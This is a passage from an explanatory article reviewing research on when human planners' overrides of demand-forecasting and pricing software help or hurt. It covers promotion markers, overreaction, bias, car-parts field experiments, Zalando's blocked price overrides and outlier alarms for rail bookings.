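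But the experiment does not prove this, because Revilla and colleagues did not record what the forecasters knew about each product. In later interviews, they learned that forecasters could find out about changes in marketing, displays and production, and about priorities for other customers. Such news may be available months ahead, which could explain the gain at 13 weeks. In the hotel data, by contrast, later adjustments were associated with larger improvements, so no single rule about timing seems likely to suit every firm.

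The figures need caution because they cover only the last of the 50 weeks, in April 2020, during the pandemic. If new products were spread evenly across the groups, only about 70 of them had full human involvement, so a few very bad forecasts could have had a large effect. The description of the 13-week measure is also unclear. It may be the forecast divided by actual demand, in which case 159% would mean 59% too high and 78% would mean 22% too low. Full involvement would still be best for established products and worst for new ones.

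### Recording the event instead of adjusting for it

A planner who knows about a promotion can enter it in the software instead of changing the forecast, and the software can estimate the effect from past promotions. Suppose the cereal's last three promotions added 240, 300 and 360 boxes. If those months are marked in the software, it can estimate an average effect of 300. When the planner marks May as a promotion month, the forecast rises by 300 boxes to 1,300.

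Trapero and colleagues tested a simple version of this at the household products manufacturer. Their model can be written as:

forecast = current sales level + (promotion effect × P)

P is 1 in a promotion week and 0 otherwise. The full model also lets the promotion's effect change from week to week. After each week, the model adjusts its estimate of the sales level by a fraction of its latest error. Because the model accounts for the promotion separately, a peak that it expected does not raise this estimate. Without P, and with a fraction of 0.2, a promotion that added 300 boxes would raise the next forecast by 60 boxes just as the promotion ended.

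In promotion weeks, the planners' adjusted forecasts had 14% more error than the system forecasts, by the ratio measure described earlier. The model with the marker had 7% less error than the system forecasts, even without any information about discounts or advertising. Outside promotion weeks, its error was almost the same as the system's, so the cleaner sales level brought little benefit.

The planners still knew something that the marker left out, possibly the size of each promotion. When the researchers combined the model's forecasts with the planners', the result had the lowest error on promotion weeks held back for testing. A firm might not get the same gain, because planners could change their behaviour once they knew that a formula would correct their numbers.

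Forecasters can build more of their knowledge of events into the model. *On the identification of sales forecasting models in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2014) examined models that use features of each promotion, such as price and display, in place of expert adjustments. Their model substantially outperformed both the experts and standard statistical forecasts. Lancaster University's *New research insights on how to best Forecast for Promotions* adds that human expertise still improved the forecasts under some conditions.

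Planners can also misuse event markers. At the British retailer, Sroginis found that planners could identify important events and add them to the model, but they did so inconsistently and too often, which made the method less effective than she had expected. If a planner marks a weekend when sales rose by chance, the software may attribute the rise to the event and forecast it again next time. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping a marker only if several past cases show an effect. Marking an event is still easier than estimating a number, and one entry can apply to many products.

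Software has no past data from which to estimate the effect of an unprecedented event, such as a fire at a competitor's factory, so the planner has to estimate it. The best starting point is probably the nearest comparable case, such as the last time that competitor ran out of stock. Afterward, the firm can record what happened to sales so that the next planner has a case to start from.

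## Why people change forecasts that need no change

When planners have no information that the software lacks, they usually do best to leave its forecast alone, but many firms change forecasts routinely. For *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States. On average, the forecasters took a quarter of their forecasts straight from a statistical method, made a quarter by judgment alone and combined the two for the other half. So they changed about two-thirds of the statistical forecasts, either by adjusting them or by averaging them with their own.

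Many of these forecasters could not have known whether the changes were worth making. Nearly 64% said they documented their reasons, but only 44% said they reviewed whether adjustments improved accuracy. Even the 64% may be too high. In the paper's four case studies, apparently of the four British companies discussed earlier, many of the recorded reasons were in unintelligible shorthand, and none of the companies had sorted them into searchable categories.

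A firm can still find out why its adjustment rate is high if it has kept the automated and adjusted forecasts and the date of each change, because the common causes should produce different patterns in these records.

### Finding a reason for every movement

People rarely accept that a rise or fall in sales is random, because they can nearly always think of a cause. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* gives an example from December 2003, when US government bond prices rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein and fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements.

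The drug maker among the four British companies did much the same every month. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed its forecasting over 15 years. At the start, its managers held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of their combined time. In one meeting, they looked for the cause of every movement in the last three months' sales. Someone asked, "Why was October low and November high?" A colleague replied that they always did better in November, then admitted they hadn't the year before.

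The company's forecasters also redrew the software's trend lines before the meetings. They usually fitted a line to two years of sales, sometimes to only six months, and moved it with a mouse until it looked right. Their median error was 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for the software without their changes. The second figure is an estimate because the company had not kept the original forecasts, so the researchers recreated them with another program. If that estimate is about right, the redrawing did no harm but wasted a lot of time.

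A real planner who changes a forecast may have useful information, but an experiment can rule this out. *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) describes one by Lim and O'Connor (1995). Graduate students played a marketing manager who could accept or change a good statistical forecast. The sales history contained no special events, and the researchers paid the students for accuracy. The screen continuously showed what they had earned and what they would have earned by changing nothing. They still changed a large share of the forecasts and earned less as a result. In a second experiment, Lim and O'Connor made the forecast far better than any real one by averaging it with the actual sales figure. The students changed fewer forecasts but still changed some.

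A firm can check its records for signs that planners are reading patterns into noise by looking at forecasts for products with steady sales, in months with no promotion or other known event. If planners change those forecasts almost as often as the rest, they probably are. Their notes will tend to explain past sales rather than name an upcoming event. Their changes should also be almost unrelated to the system forecast's errors, so the ratio in the earlier test for squared error would be close to zero.

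### Reacting to the last error

Suppose the forecast was 100 and customers bought 120. How much of the 20 belongs in the next forecast depends on whether demand has really shifted. Kremer and colleagues (2011), whose study *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes, examined how people forecast a series with two kinds of random change, noise that disappears the next week and shifts that last. If n is the standard deviation of the noise, c is that of the shifts and W = c²/n², the best share of the last error to carry forward is:

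2 ÷ (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

If demand never shifts, the share to carry forward is zero and the next forecast should stay at 100. If the shifts are typically four times as large as the noise, W is 16, the share is 94% and the forecast should rise to about 119. The hypothesis was that people carry forward too much when demand is steady and too little when it is unstable. Overreaction is therefore the more likely mistake for a product with steady sales.

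When planners react to noise, their adjustments tend to follow the previous month's forecast error. A firm can check for this on products with steady demand by counting how often planners raised the forecast after demand had exceeded it. If they raise and lower forecasts equally often, whatever the last error was, the figure should be about half. A figure of 80% would suggest that they are reacting to noise, unless the software's forecasts for those products are always too low.

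### Repeating a bad adjustment

Planners may react differently to errors they caused themselves. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, studied what managers did after a badly wrong adjustment. They analysed 18,192 adjustments to the forecasts of 774 products over two years, using Franses and Legerstee's drug-company database.

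They divided each adjustment by the error of the system forecast (a ÷ e in the earlier notation), so a perfect correction scores 1. They called a score below −1 or above 3 a big loss, meaning the adjusted forecast missed by more than twice as much as the system forecast did. If the system forecast is 100 and demand is 110, a manager who enters 135 or 85 has a big loss. About a quarter of all adjustments were big losses.

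Petropoulos and colleagues expected managers to overreact to their last error, for example by cutting the forecast after one that was far too high. Instead, after a bad adjustment, managers were more likely to make another in the same direction, often a large one. Another big loss came next 33% of the time after a big loss, compared with 23% after other adjustments. In the month after a big loss, the managers' forecasts had 14% more error than the system forecasts, while in other months they had about 2% less.

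Petropoulos and colleagues concluded that managers were acting boldly on unreliable or misread information, and stuck to it after the sales figures had shown them to be wrong. They also tested three other explanations and found evidence against each. The first was that managers deliberately forecast high because running out of a drug is worse than holding too much. But 42% of the adjustments were cuts, and this motive should produce steady, moderate increases rather than occasional huge ones. The second was that managers expected the right event in the wrong month. The software's errors should then have been unusually large once the event arrived, but they were smaller than normal in the month after two big losses. The third was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an exceptional month will soon be balanced by its opposite. That should have made the software's errors unusually large just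 before a big loss, but they were slightly smaller than normal.

Habit could also explain much of this. A manager who adds 20% to the same forecast every month will repeat the direction of every bad adjustment without reacting to any of them. Franses and Legerstee had found that managers' changes at this company were largely predictable from their earlier ones. The definition of a big loss also makes repeats likely for products the software forecasts accurately, because e is small and even a modest adjustment can count as a big loss month after month. The study therefore shows that bad adjustments come in runs, but it is weaker evidence that one causes the next.

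Persistence appears in the records as repeated changes to the same product's forecast in the same direction, whether or not the earlier ones helped. A firm may well find both this and overreaction to the last error. Fildes and Goodwin cite an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people soon lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. People seem more tolerant of errors in human judgment, so the same planner could react too strongly to the software's errors and too little to their own.

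### Forecasts that are too high

People raise forecasts above likely demand for several reasons, the most innocent of which is optimism. Fildes and Goodwin blamed it for the British manufacturers' poor upward adjustments. Asking a second person to check may not help much. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran experiments in which a supervisor chose between an AI system's forecast and a planner's revision of it. The supervisors were overoptimistic even when told how often revisions improved the forecast.

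Other planners, including those at the British retailer, add safety stock to the forecast, which is the reserve a firm holds in case demand is high. Four people there handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week and estimated the effects of promotions and the need for stock at the same time. Judged as demand forecasts, 83% of their increases were too large or in the wrong direction.

A planner can also confuse a forecast with a target. If the annual plan requires sales of 12,000 boxes and the system's forecasts add up to 11,000, raising the forecasts makes the plan look achievable but does not increase demand. Petropoulos and colleagues list budgets and senior managers' targets among the main reasons for adjustments.

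Pressure from other departments can push a forecast up or down. Operations staff may want a high forecast so that the firm doesn't run out of stock, while sales staff whose pay depends on beating the forecast may want a low one. At the drug maker, review meetings let product managers show off their knowledge of the market and push forecasts in directions that suited them. In one meeting, about animal medicines, nobody challenged the product manager's figures. This evidence comes from interviews and observed meetings, and the researchers did not measure how much each department changed the forecasts. In some other companies they visited, sales staff took little interest in forecasts, so sales pressure can't be the cause everywhere.

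All of these causes can produce forecasts that are too high on average, so a firm can't identify the cause from bias alone. The timing and pattern of the errors should help.

| Likely cause | Pattern in the adjusted forecasts | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Too high mainly for promotions and new products | Expected and actual effect of each past promotion |
| Safety stock | Too high in most months, especially for products the firm least wants to run out of | Whether demand exceeds the forecast in only a small, steady share of months |
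| Target | Total close to the budget, even when recent sales are not | Whether forecasts change when the budget does |
| Pressure from sales staff | Too high or too low depending on how the firm pays them | Each department's proposed change, stored separately |

Optimism and sales pressure are hard to separate in practice, because a planner may sincerely believe an enthusiastic sales manager.

### Showing that one is working

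About a third of the adjustments in the four British companies changed the forecast by less than 10%. Fildes and Goodwin compare the smallest ones to a calling card, which a forecaster leaves to show that the job is still being done. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then tire and accept the rest once they have done enough to justify the meeting. A firm can easily test this anecdote by shuffling the order of the forecasts and comparing the share that people change at the start and end of each meeting. The shuffling is needed because many meetings begin with the most important products.

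Planners may also want to look skilled, which takes more than a small adjustment. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show why someone might contradict software that forecasts better than they do. Suppose planners predict whether demand will rise or fall. Half are skilled and right 90% of the time, the others are right 60% of the time, and the software is right 75% of the time. Each planner knows whether they are skilled, but the manager doesn't.

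Without the software, the manager can judge planners only by results. The chance that a planner is skilled is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, after a correct forecast, and 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, after a wrong one, so each planner does best by forecasting honestly. Once the software arrives, the firm would like the less skilled planners to copy it and the skilled ones to use their own judgment. But then only skilled planners would disagree with the software, so the less skilled ones would start disagreeing too, to appear skilled. In the outcome Weitzner describes, less skilled planners sometimes override the software when their own view differs from it. This makes forecasts less accurate than they could be, and in some cases less accurate than the software alone.

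The model is theoretical, and Weitzner notes that data on how employees use algorithms inside firms are limited. But it fits what happened at Tempur-Pedic, where salespeople made fewer frivolous changes once their manager stopped requiring changes. I would expect a planner who wants to look busy to make many tiny changes across all kinds of products, and one who wants to look skilled to make bolder changes, probably to the forecasts that the boss looks at.

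### The effect of the screen

The software's design sometimes leads people to change forecasts unnecessarily. For the experiment in *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, Schwartz and Cohen (2004) divided 57 hotel revenue managers among four versions of a forecasting program. All four versions gave the same forecasts, but they ran either quickly or slowly, with or without a chart.

Managers with the slow program and no chart made the smallest volume of adjustments, about half that of managers with the fast program and a chart. Managers with the slow program and an interactive chart made the largest. Speed therefore had no simple effect, but the larger volumes in both chart groups suggest that a chart encourages people to look for patterns. Each group had only about 14 managers, so some of the difference could be chance. Still, the experiment suggests that an adjustment doesn't always reflect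 something the manager knows.

A manager's confidence is not much of a guide to accuracy either. *Subjective Estimates of Occupancy Forecast Uncertainty by Hotel Revenue Managers* (2008), which also studied 57 experienced managers, found that stated uncertainty varied with experience and gender but was unrelated to forecast accuracy.

Other experiments show that people change fewer forecasts when they feel a person has already helped produce them. Önkal and colleagues describe one in which users who chose the forecasting method themselves changed 16% of the forecasts, while those who left the choice to the software changed 37%. In their own experiment, 86 business students received the same share price forecasts. Those who believed an expert had already adjusted the forecasts changed them less than those who believed they came straight from the software. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting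 Support Systems* (2024) discusses the related idea that people who can see how a forecast was built will trust it more and make fewer unnecessary changes.

The software's screen may be prompting unnecessary changes if the adjustment rate jumps after an update even though the system's forecasts are as accurate as before. The same is true if two teams with similar products but different screens adjust at very different rates.

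### When AI replaces the old software

A new forecasting system changes planners' expectations as well as the forecasts they see. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one.

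In both settings, users lowered forecasts that tended to be too high, raised those that tended to be too low, and made smaller adjustments as the system improved. This is mostly sensible, since a better forecast needs less correction. But users reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when the forecasts came from AI. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

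In the journal article, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that calling the system AI made no significant difference in the laboratory once they had accounted for performance, but users at the retailer made significantly larger adjustments to the AI forecasts. This may be because the experiments varied only what participants were told about the algorithm and how well it performed, while the retailer's staff also had to get used to a new system in place of one they knew. The retailer did not assign the two systems at random, so the larger adjustments there may be due to the change of system rather than to AI. The stronger reaction to poor AI forecasts is better supported because it appeared in both settings.

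A firm that sees adjustments grow after such a switch can compare how planners responded to errors of the same size before and after it. Suppose that when the old system missed by 100 units, planners changed the next forecast by 20 on average, and when the new system misses by 100, they change it by 35. Because the errors are the same size, the extra 15 is a reaction to the new system. This reaction should shrink as the system improves and planners get used to it. If adjustments stay large even on products that the new system forecasts well, the cause is probably something else, such as planners adding the effect of promotions that the AI has already included.

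## Whether overrides raise or lower profit

Two forecast errors of the same size can cost a firm different amounts. Suppose a retailer earns $50 on each alternator it sells and $3 on each wiper blade, and loses $5 on any part it can't sell. The system forecast is 10 too low for alternators and exactly right for wiper blades. A planner raises the alternator forecast by 4 and the wiper forecast by 6. Total error rises from 10 units to 12, so forecast value added is negative. But the retailer earns $200 from four more alternators and loses $30 on six unsold wiper blades, so profit rises by $170.

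A firm that weights its errors by cost still does not know what profit it would have made without the override. If software removes a part from a store, the firm cannot see how many it would have sold there. If a manager cuts a price, the firm sees demand only at the lower price. Managers also choose which decisions to override, so the remaining decisions are a poor comparison. A field experiment avoids these problems.

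### Keeping parts that the software would remove

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran such an experiment with a US retailer of replacement car parts. Drivers rarely wait for an out-of-stock part, yet most parts sell slowly. According to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, George Mason University's account of the trial, retailers in this industry turn over their stock only about once a year.

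The retailer's software used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to forecast demand for each part in each store. It then flagged poor sellers for removal to free up shelf space. Merchants, the employees who decide what the stores stock, kept flagged parts more than half the time.

For each part, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%, so the same store could follow the software on one part and a merchant on another. The 12-month trial involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main analysis covers 4,397 because the retailer left parts flagged in fewer than 30 stores to the merchants.

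The researchers calculated profit for each part in each store, subtracting the cost of holding stock and allowing for leftover inventory. The company put the holding cost at 25% of the part's cost, so holding a $40 part costs $10. If the retailer earns $30 on the sale, keeping the part is profitable only if the chance of selling it is better than one in three.

The merchants' overrides reduced the profitability of the parts in the trial by 5.77%. This estimate is somewhat uncertain, because in most robustness checks the overall loss was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

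The differences between stages of the product life cycle are much clearer. On growth-stage parts, which are new to the market, the merchants' decisions earned over 23% more profit than the software's. On mature and declining parts, they earned less. The average gain per part per store on growth-stage parts was two and a half to four times the average loss on the others. But the vast majority of parts were mature or declining, so the merchants' decisions reduced profit overall.

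Kesavan and Kushwaha think merchants did better on new parts because they could talk to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are failing before an independent retailer has sold many. In interviews, the researchers heard that merchants and suppliers often share this information. That makes the explanation plausible, although the trial did not record what the merchants knew about each part.

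### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the opposite result from a later experiment. Merchants at a car-parts chain could change the demand forecasts fed into an algorithm that made the stocking decisions. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone.

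| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | Whether a flagged part stayed in a store | The forecast the algorithm used |
| What the retailer assigned | Stores, separately for each part | Whole parts |
| Parts analysed | 4,397 | 17,476 |
| Merchants' effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix describes the experiment, which involved 24 merchants and parts from 96 suppliers. The retailer let the algorithm work alone on one group of parts and let merchants adjust the forecast for another. Before the experiment, the two groups had similar profit margins, inventory and supplier sizes. For the average part, the experiment covered decisions to add it to about 5 stores and remove it from about 21.

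Merchants used this freedom often, changing the forecasts for about 80% of established parts. On average, they changed forecasts by 17% for the higher-earning established parts and by 13% for the lower-earning ones. Frequent adjustment, which can be a sign of habit, can therefore occur alongside higher profit.

The gain remained when the researchers removed extreme profits, assumed a higher or lower cost of holding stock, or ignored leftover inventory. It also remained when they left out products with no sales, which cut the sample from 454,252 part-store combinations to 45,775. With sales this sparse, forecasts of zero would often have the lowest absolute error.

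The merchants' changes did contain information that the algorithm lacked. Kesavan and colleagues report figures that imply that for every 100 units merchants added, demand was about 87 units above the algorithm's forecast. This ratio of about 0.87 passes the earlier test for squared error, which requires a ratio above one-half. The changes moved the average forecast by only 0.32 units, so merchants were not just correcting a constant bias.

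### Where accuracy and profit part ways

The 2025 experiment measured both accuracy and profit, so it can show whether the two move together. The table gives the average squared error of the forecasts, adjusted for the number of stores each forecast covered. "Higher-earning" parts are the half that brought in the most gross margin (units sold multiplied by margin per unit) the year before.

| Parts | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes | Significant difference? |
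|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-earning half | 2.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Lower-earning half | 2.18 | 2.69 | No |
| Growth-stage | 5.98 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | No |
| From large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | No |
| From small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | No |

On established parts, the merchants' overrides raised profit but left average accuracy about the same. Accuracy probably stayed the same because the overrides reduced the squared error by 0.55 on higher-earning parts and increased it by 0.53 on lower-earning ones. This explanation is uncertain, since the reduction is significant only at the 10% level and the increase is not significant. Profit rose clearly on the higher-earning parts and did not change measurably on the others.

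Merchants' changes raised profit significantly more on parts from the 17 large suppliers than on parts from the 79 small ones, yet accuracy improved by about the same small amount for both. The researchers treat supplier size as a sign of merchants' ability to improve on the algorithm. If better information from large suppliers fully explained the larger profit gain, accuracy should have improved more on their parts too. Perhaps merchants prevented a few especially expensive errors, which would have little effect on the average error.

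Kesavan and colleagues also divided the parts into ten equal groups by the previous year's gross margin. Merchants significantly raised profit in the top three groups, which had earned 91% of that margin, and significantly reduced profit in the third and fourth groups from the bottom. About two-thirds of the merchants' total gain came from the top group.

These merchants earned more by improving the forecasts where accuracy was worth most, unlike the airline analysts who inflated forecasts to make up for a poor optimizer. But a manager who looked only at average error on established parts could still have stopped the merchants' overrides.

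### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments probably took place at the same retailer, because the researchers were planning more experiments there after the 2020 study. If so, the opposite results can't be due to differences between firms, but the software, the merchants' habits or the mix of parts could have changed between the two experiments.

The most obvious difference is that merchants overrode the software's decision in 2020 and only its forecast in 2025. This probably matters because a merchant who hears from a supplier that a new water pump fails early has learned something about total demand, but not about which stores will need the pump. If the merchant raises the forecast, the algorithm can still work out which stores should stock it, whereas a merchant who vetoes its removal store by store is doing the part of the job that software does better. George Mason University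 reports a similar proposal for the retailer, in which merchants would choose the products and the algorithm would distribute them.

This explanation has some theoretical support. According to *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, people's forecasts can improve an algorithm's performance when used as an input, even if they are less accurate than the algorithm's own. But neither experiment tested the explanation, because merchants in each could make only one kind of change. To isolate the effect of the kind of change, the retailer would have to assign some parts to forecast changes and others to decision overrides in the same period.

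The direction of the changes may also matter. In 2020, merchants could overrule the software only by keeping stock it had marked for removal, which resembles raising a forecast. In the supply-chain studies, planners who raised forecasts did worse than planners who lowered them. In 2025, merchants could move forecasts either way, and the average barely changed, which suggests that increases and cuts nearly balanced.

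Life cycle is easier to test, and it does not explain the disagreement. Merchants helped with growth-stage parts in both experiments, but in 2025 these were only 3% of the parts, and a rough calculation from the researchers' regression suggests they produced about an eighth of the total gain. Most of the gain came from established parts, the kind on which merchants had lost money in 2020.

How much the parts earned could explain more of it. In 2020, the software flagged parts that were performing poorly, so most parts in that experiment may have been low earners. In 2025, merchants either made no difference or lost money on most of the lower-earning parts. The retailer might therefore have seen a loss in 2020 even if the merchants had been changing forecasts. This is uncertain because a part can sell poorly in one store and well across the chain. The published 2020 results are split by life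 cycle, so they don't show whether the loss came mainly from low earners.

The 2025 experiment's regression included margin, life cycle and supplier size together. Each was separately associated with the merchants' gain, with the largest association for growth-stage parts. Merchants did better on parts from large suppliers, but the retailer didn't assign any of these characteristics, so the experiment doesn't show that supplier size was the reason. It also doesn't show whether the 2020 parts came from different suppliers.

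FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* suggests that pressure from store owners also influences stocking decisions. Four accounting researchers studied a car-parts retailer whose managers could override its software's choice of parts for each store. Managers overrode the software in about 48% of decisions and probably shouldn't have in 38% of all decisions, so about four in five overrides look like mistakes. The researchers still found that managers improved decisions on new products and products with volatile demand.

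Only 7% of the overrides in the company's own stores removed a part that the software recommended stocking, compared with 37% in independently owned stores. Independent owners were more worried about cash and saw the software as a way to sell them more parts. The managers tended to give in, and the stores probably lost sales as a result. A merchant who changes one forecast for the whole chain faces less of this pressure than one who negotiates over each store's stock. The study was not an experiment, and it did not compare these two arrangements.

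### Managers who override prices at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, managers can override prices set by an algorithm. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments that tested these overrides. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

Each week, software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. An optimizer then picks a discount between 0% and 70%, subject to limits such as a maximum weekly price change. Category managers, who specialise in a type of clothing, can then propose only lower prices. Their discount applies in every country, while the optimizer can set a different one for each. Other managers approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. These overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of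 revenue but only 7% of profit.

The researchers first ran a pilot on overrides they expected to do badly. They ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margin that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price, and used only the worse half. The pilot covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Zalando blocked the overrides for a randomly chosen group of products and allowed them for the rest. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to behave differently.

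The second, much larger experiment ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking affected the products that had overrides.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: the half with the worse predictions | −65% | −60% | +237% |
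| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: the half with the worse predictions | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: the half with the better predictions | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The researchers calculated the 237% by dividing the gain by the size of the profit or loss that the products would have made with the overrides in place. That amount was small, so the 237% does not mean that Zalando could more than triple its profit. In one half of the pilot's products, the overrides led to a loss. If a product were losing €1 a day and blocking the override turned this into a profit of €1.37, the formula would also give 237%. The result does show that many of these discounts were too deep. When Zalando blocked them, prices rose by roughly a third and the products earned more from far fewer sales.

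The pilot is weak evidence about overrides in general, because the researchers had selected the ones most likely to fail. In the second experiment, blocking all overrides reduced profit by an estimated 13% on the affected products, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 29% to a gain of about 4%. The estimated loss across the whole assortment was 3.6%. Neither effect was statistically significant. The estimates suggest that the managers' overrides helped, but they are too imprecise to establish it.

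Splitting the overrides by predicted quality is more informative. When Zalando blocked the better half, profit on those products fell by 32%, so those overrides had been worth making. Blocking the worse half was estimated to raise profit, as in the pilot, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Huelden and colleagues attribute the bad overrides partly to managers setting the same discount in every country. Suppose a coat sells slowly in Spain and quickly in Sweden. A manager who cuts its price by 30% in both countries may clear the Spanish stock, but loses revenue from Swedish customers who would have paid more. Blocking the overrides made prices vary more between countries, which fits this explanation.

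The good overrides may have worked because managers could go beyond the algorithm's limits. A manager who knows a style of boot is quickly falling out of fashion can discount it heavily at once, while the algorithm has to lower the price in steps. Huelden and colleagues believe this mechanism matters, but they did not test it.

Zalando's results also weaken the idea that people should change only inputs. Its category managers overrode the algorithm's final price, as the merchants in 2020 overrode an algorithm's final stocking decision, and about half of the managers' overrides raised profit. But prices and stocking decisions are different enough that changing inputs may still have had an advantage at the car-parts retailer.

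Zalando's profit figures all cover only two weeks, so they probably make the algorithm look better than it was. Blocking the overrides left the company with more unsold clothes, which lose value as the season ends and may need deeper discounts later. The figures leave out that cost. The 2020 car-parts experiment lasted a year and allowed for leftover stock, so its profit figure is more complete.

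## How to choose which forecasts people review and how to use their changes

At Zalando, the better half of the managers' overrides was worth keeping but the worse half probably was not, so a firm gains if it can tell them apart before acting on them. It can limit which forecasts people review, ask for information before allowing a change, or use only part of the change.

### Reviewing everything, or blocking small changes

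The simplest rule is to let planners review every forecast. Planners can then add any useful news they have, and the firm gets records for every kind of product, which it needs to learn where people improve forecasts. But reviewing every forecast takes a lot of time and gives planners many chances to react to noise.

Some firms might therefore have the software refuse changes below a minimum size. Cancelling small changes in the records of the four British companies did not reliably improve accuracy, but that test assumed that the rule would not otherwise affect how planners behaved. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested the rule by asking 130 business students in Sydney to forecast a product's demand for 41 months. Nine of the months had a promotion, seven had only rumours, such as a sales manager's gut feeling, and 25 had neither.

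The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first could change the system forecast freely. Any change the second group made had to be at least 31 units for products with steady sales and 51 for erratic ones, which was low enough to allow for almost every past promotion. The third group saw advice on screen if they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, or left it alone in a month with one.

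| Group | Average size of change | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 23.2% | 23.4% |
| Small changes blocked | 31.2% | 27.1% |
| Advice on screen | 16.9% | 23.4% |
| System forecast alone | – | 22.4% |

The error is measured against underlying demand, without random noise. Blocking small changes made the forecasts significantly worse, partly because students padded their changes to get past the limit. When the software refused a change in a month with only a rumour, students entered a larger one two-thirds of the time, and 79% of those larger changes made the forecast worse. In ordinary months they did this 35% of the time, and 93% of the larger changes made the forecast worse. The limit also discouraged useful changes. In promotion months, students with the limit tried to adjust 65% of forecasts, compared with 76% for students without it.

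The software's advice was sound, but students still went ahead with 77% of the changes it advised against. Working planners might pad their changes less than students did, because a manager can ask them to explain a large change. But they have the same reason to pad, so a firm that sets a minimum size for changes should check whether many start to fall just above it.

### Reviewing forecasts with a known event

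The same experiment is good evidence for choosing which forecasts people review based on the type of event. Among students who could change forecasts freely, 83% of changes improved accuracy in promotion months, compared with 30% in rumour months and 21% in ordinary months. The software showed them the estimated effect of similar past promotions, so they had help with the size of a change as well as its direction.

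This rule's weakness is that planners decide what counts as an event. The students in the free group tried to adjust about half of the forecasts in rumour months, and at the British household goods retailer, nearly every note mentioned a promotion or special event. The rule should work better if the event comes from a record that the planner doesn't control, such as a customer's signed order, and if the software has not already allowed for it.

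A firm can also choose by product. Goodwin and colleagues cite research by Willemain, who found that adjustment is likely to improve accuracy where a naive forecast beats a more sophisticated one. A firm can calculate this for each product in advance. If it can't soon repair the software's forecasts for those products, it makes sense for planners to review them. The product's age and the forecast horizon may also matter. In the randomised trial by Revilla and colleagues, full human involvement helped most with established products 13 weeks ahead and did harm with new ones.

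### Outlier alarms

An outlier alarm searches the bookings for signs of events, so it can detect ones that planners haven't heard about. Rennie and colleagues designed one for airlines and railways. It treats the bookings for each departure as a curve over time and measures how close each curve lies to the centre of the others. It then flags a curve if an ordinary one would rarely be that far from the centre. For departures still on sale, the software first projects the bookings forward to the departure date, which helps it detect unusual demand sooner.

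The study tested the alarm on 1,387 departures of one daily Deutsche Bahn service in Germany. The alarm flagged 66 of them, about 5%, and 30 of those matched public holidays or other known events. Looking back, the railway's experts thought correcting the forecast would have helped for most of the flagged departures. The study did not test whether analysts would have made the right correction at the time.

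In simulations where demand was 12.5% or 25% away from the forecast, replacing the wrong forecast with the right one raised revenue by 3% to 7% on average. This is an upper limit, because it assumes perfect corrections. The gain also depends on the method used to set booking limits. With an older method that already held too many seats for high fares, correcting a forecast that was too low reduced revenue by 2.5% to 4.2% on average.

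The alarm worked poorly very early in the booking period, when few people had booked, and it was little better than guessing when demand had shifted by only 1%. An analyst who knows about a trade fair six months ahead is still useful, because the alarm can't detect the extra demand until people start booking.

Outlier detection can also flag more departures than analysts have time to review. Deutsche Bahn's experts estimate that analysts can reasonably adjust less than 1% of forecasts, which would be at most 13 of the 1,387 departures. Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier detection in network revenue management*, therefore rank the flagged departures. A departure scores higher when its bookings are further from normal and when they look unusual on more connected stretches of the route. In simulations with five unusual departures out of 500, the top-ranked departure was almost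 always one of the five. A shorter list contains fewer false alarms but misses more real events. Rennie and colleagues add that the ranking could include fares or the revenue at risk, which would suit a firm that cares more about profit than forecast error.

### A model trained on past overrides

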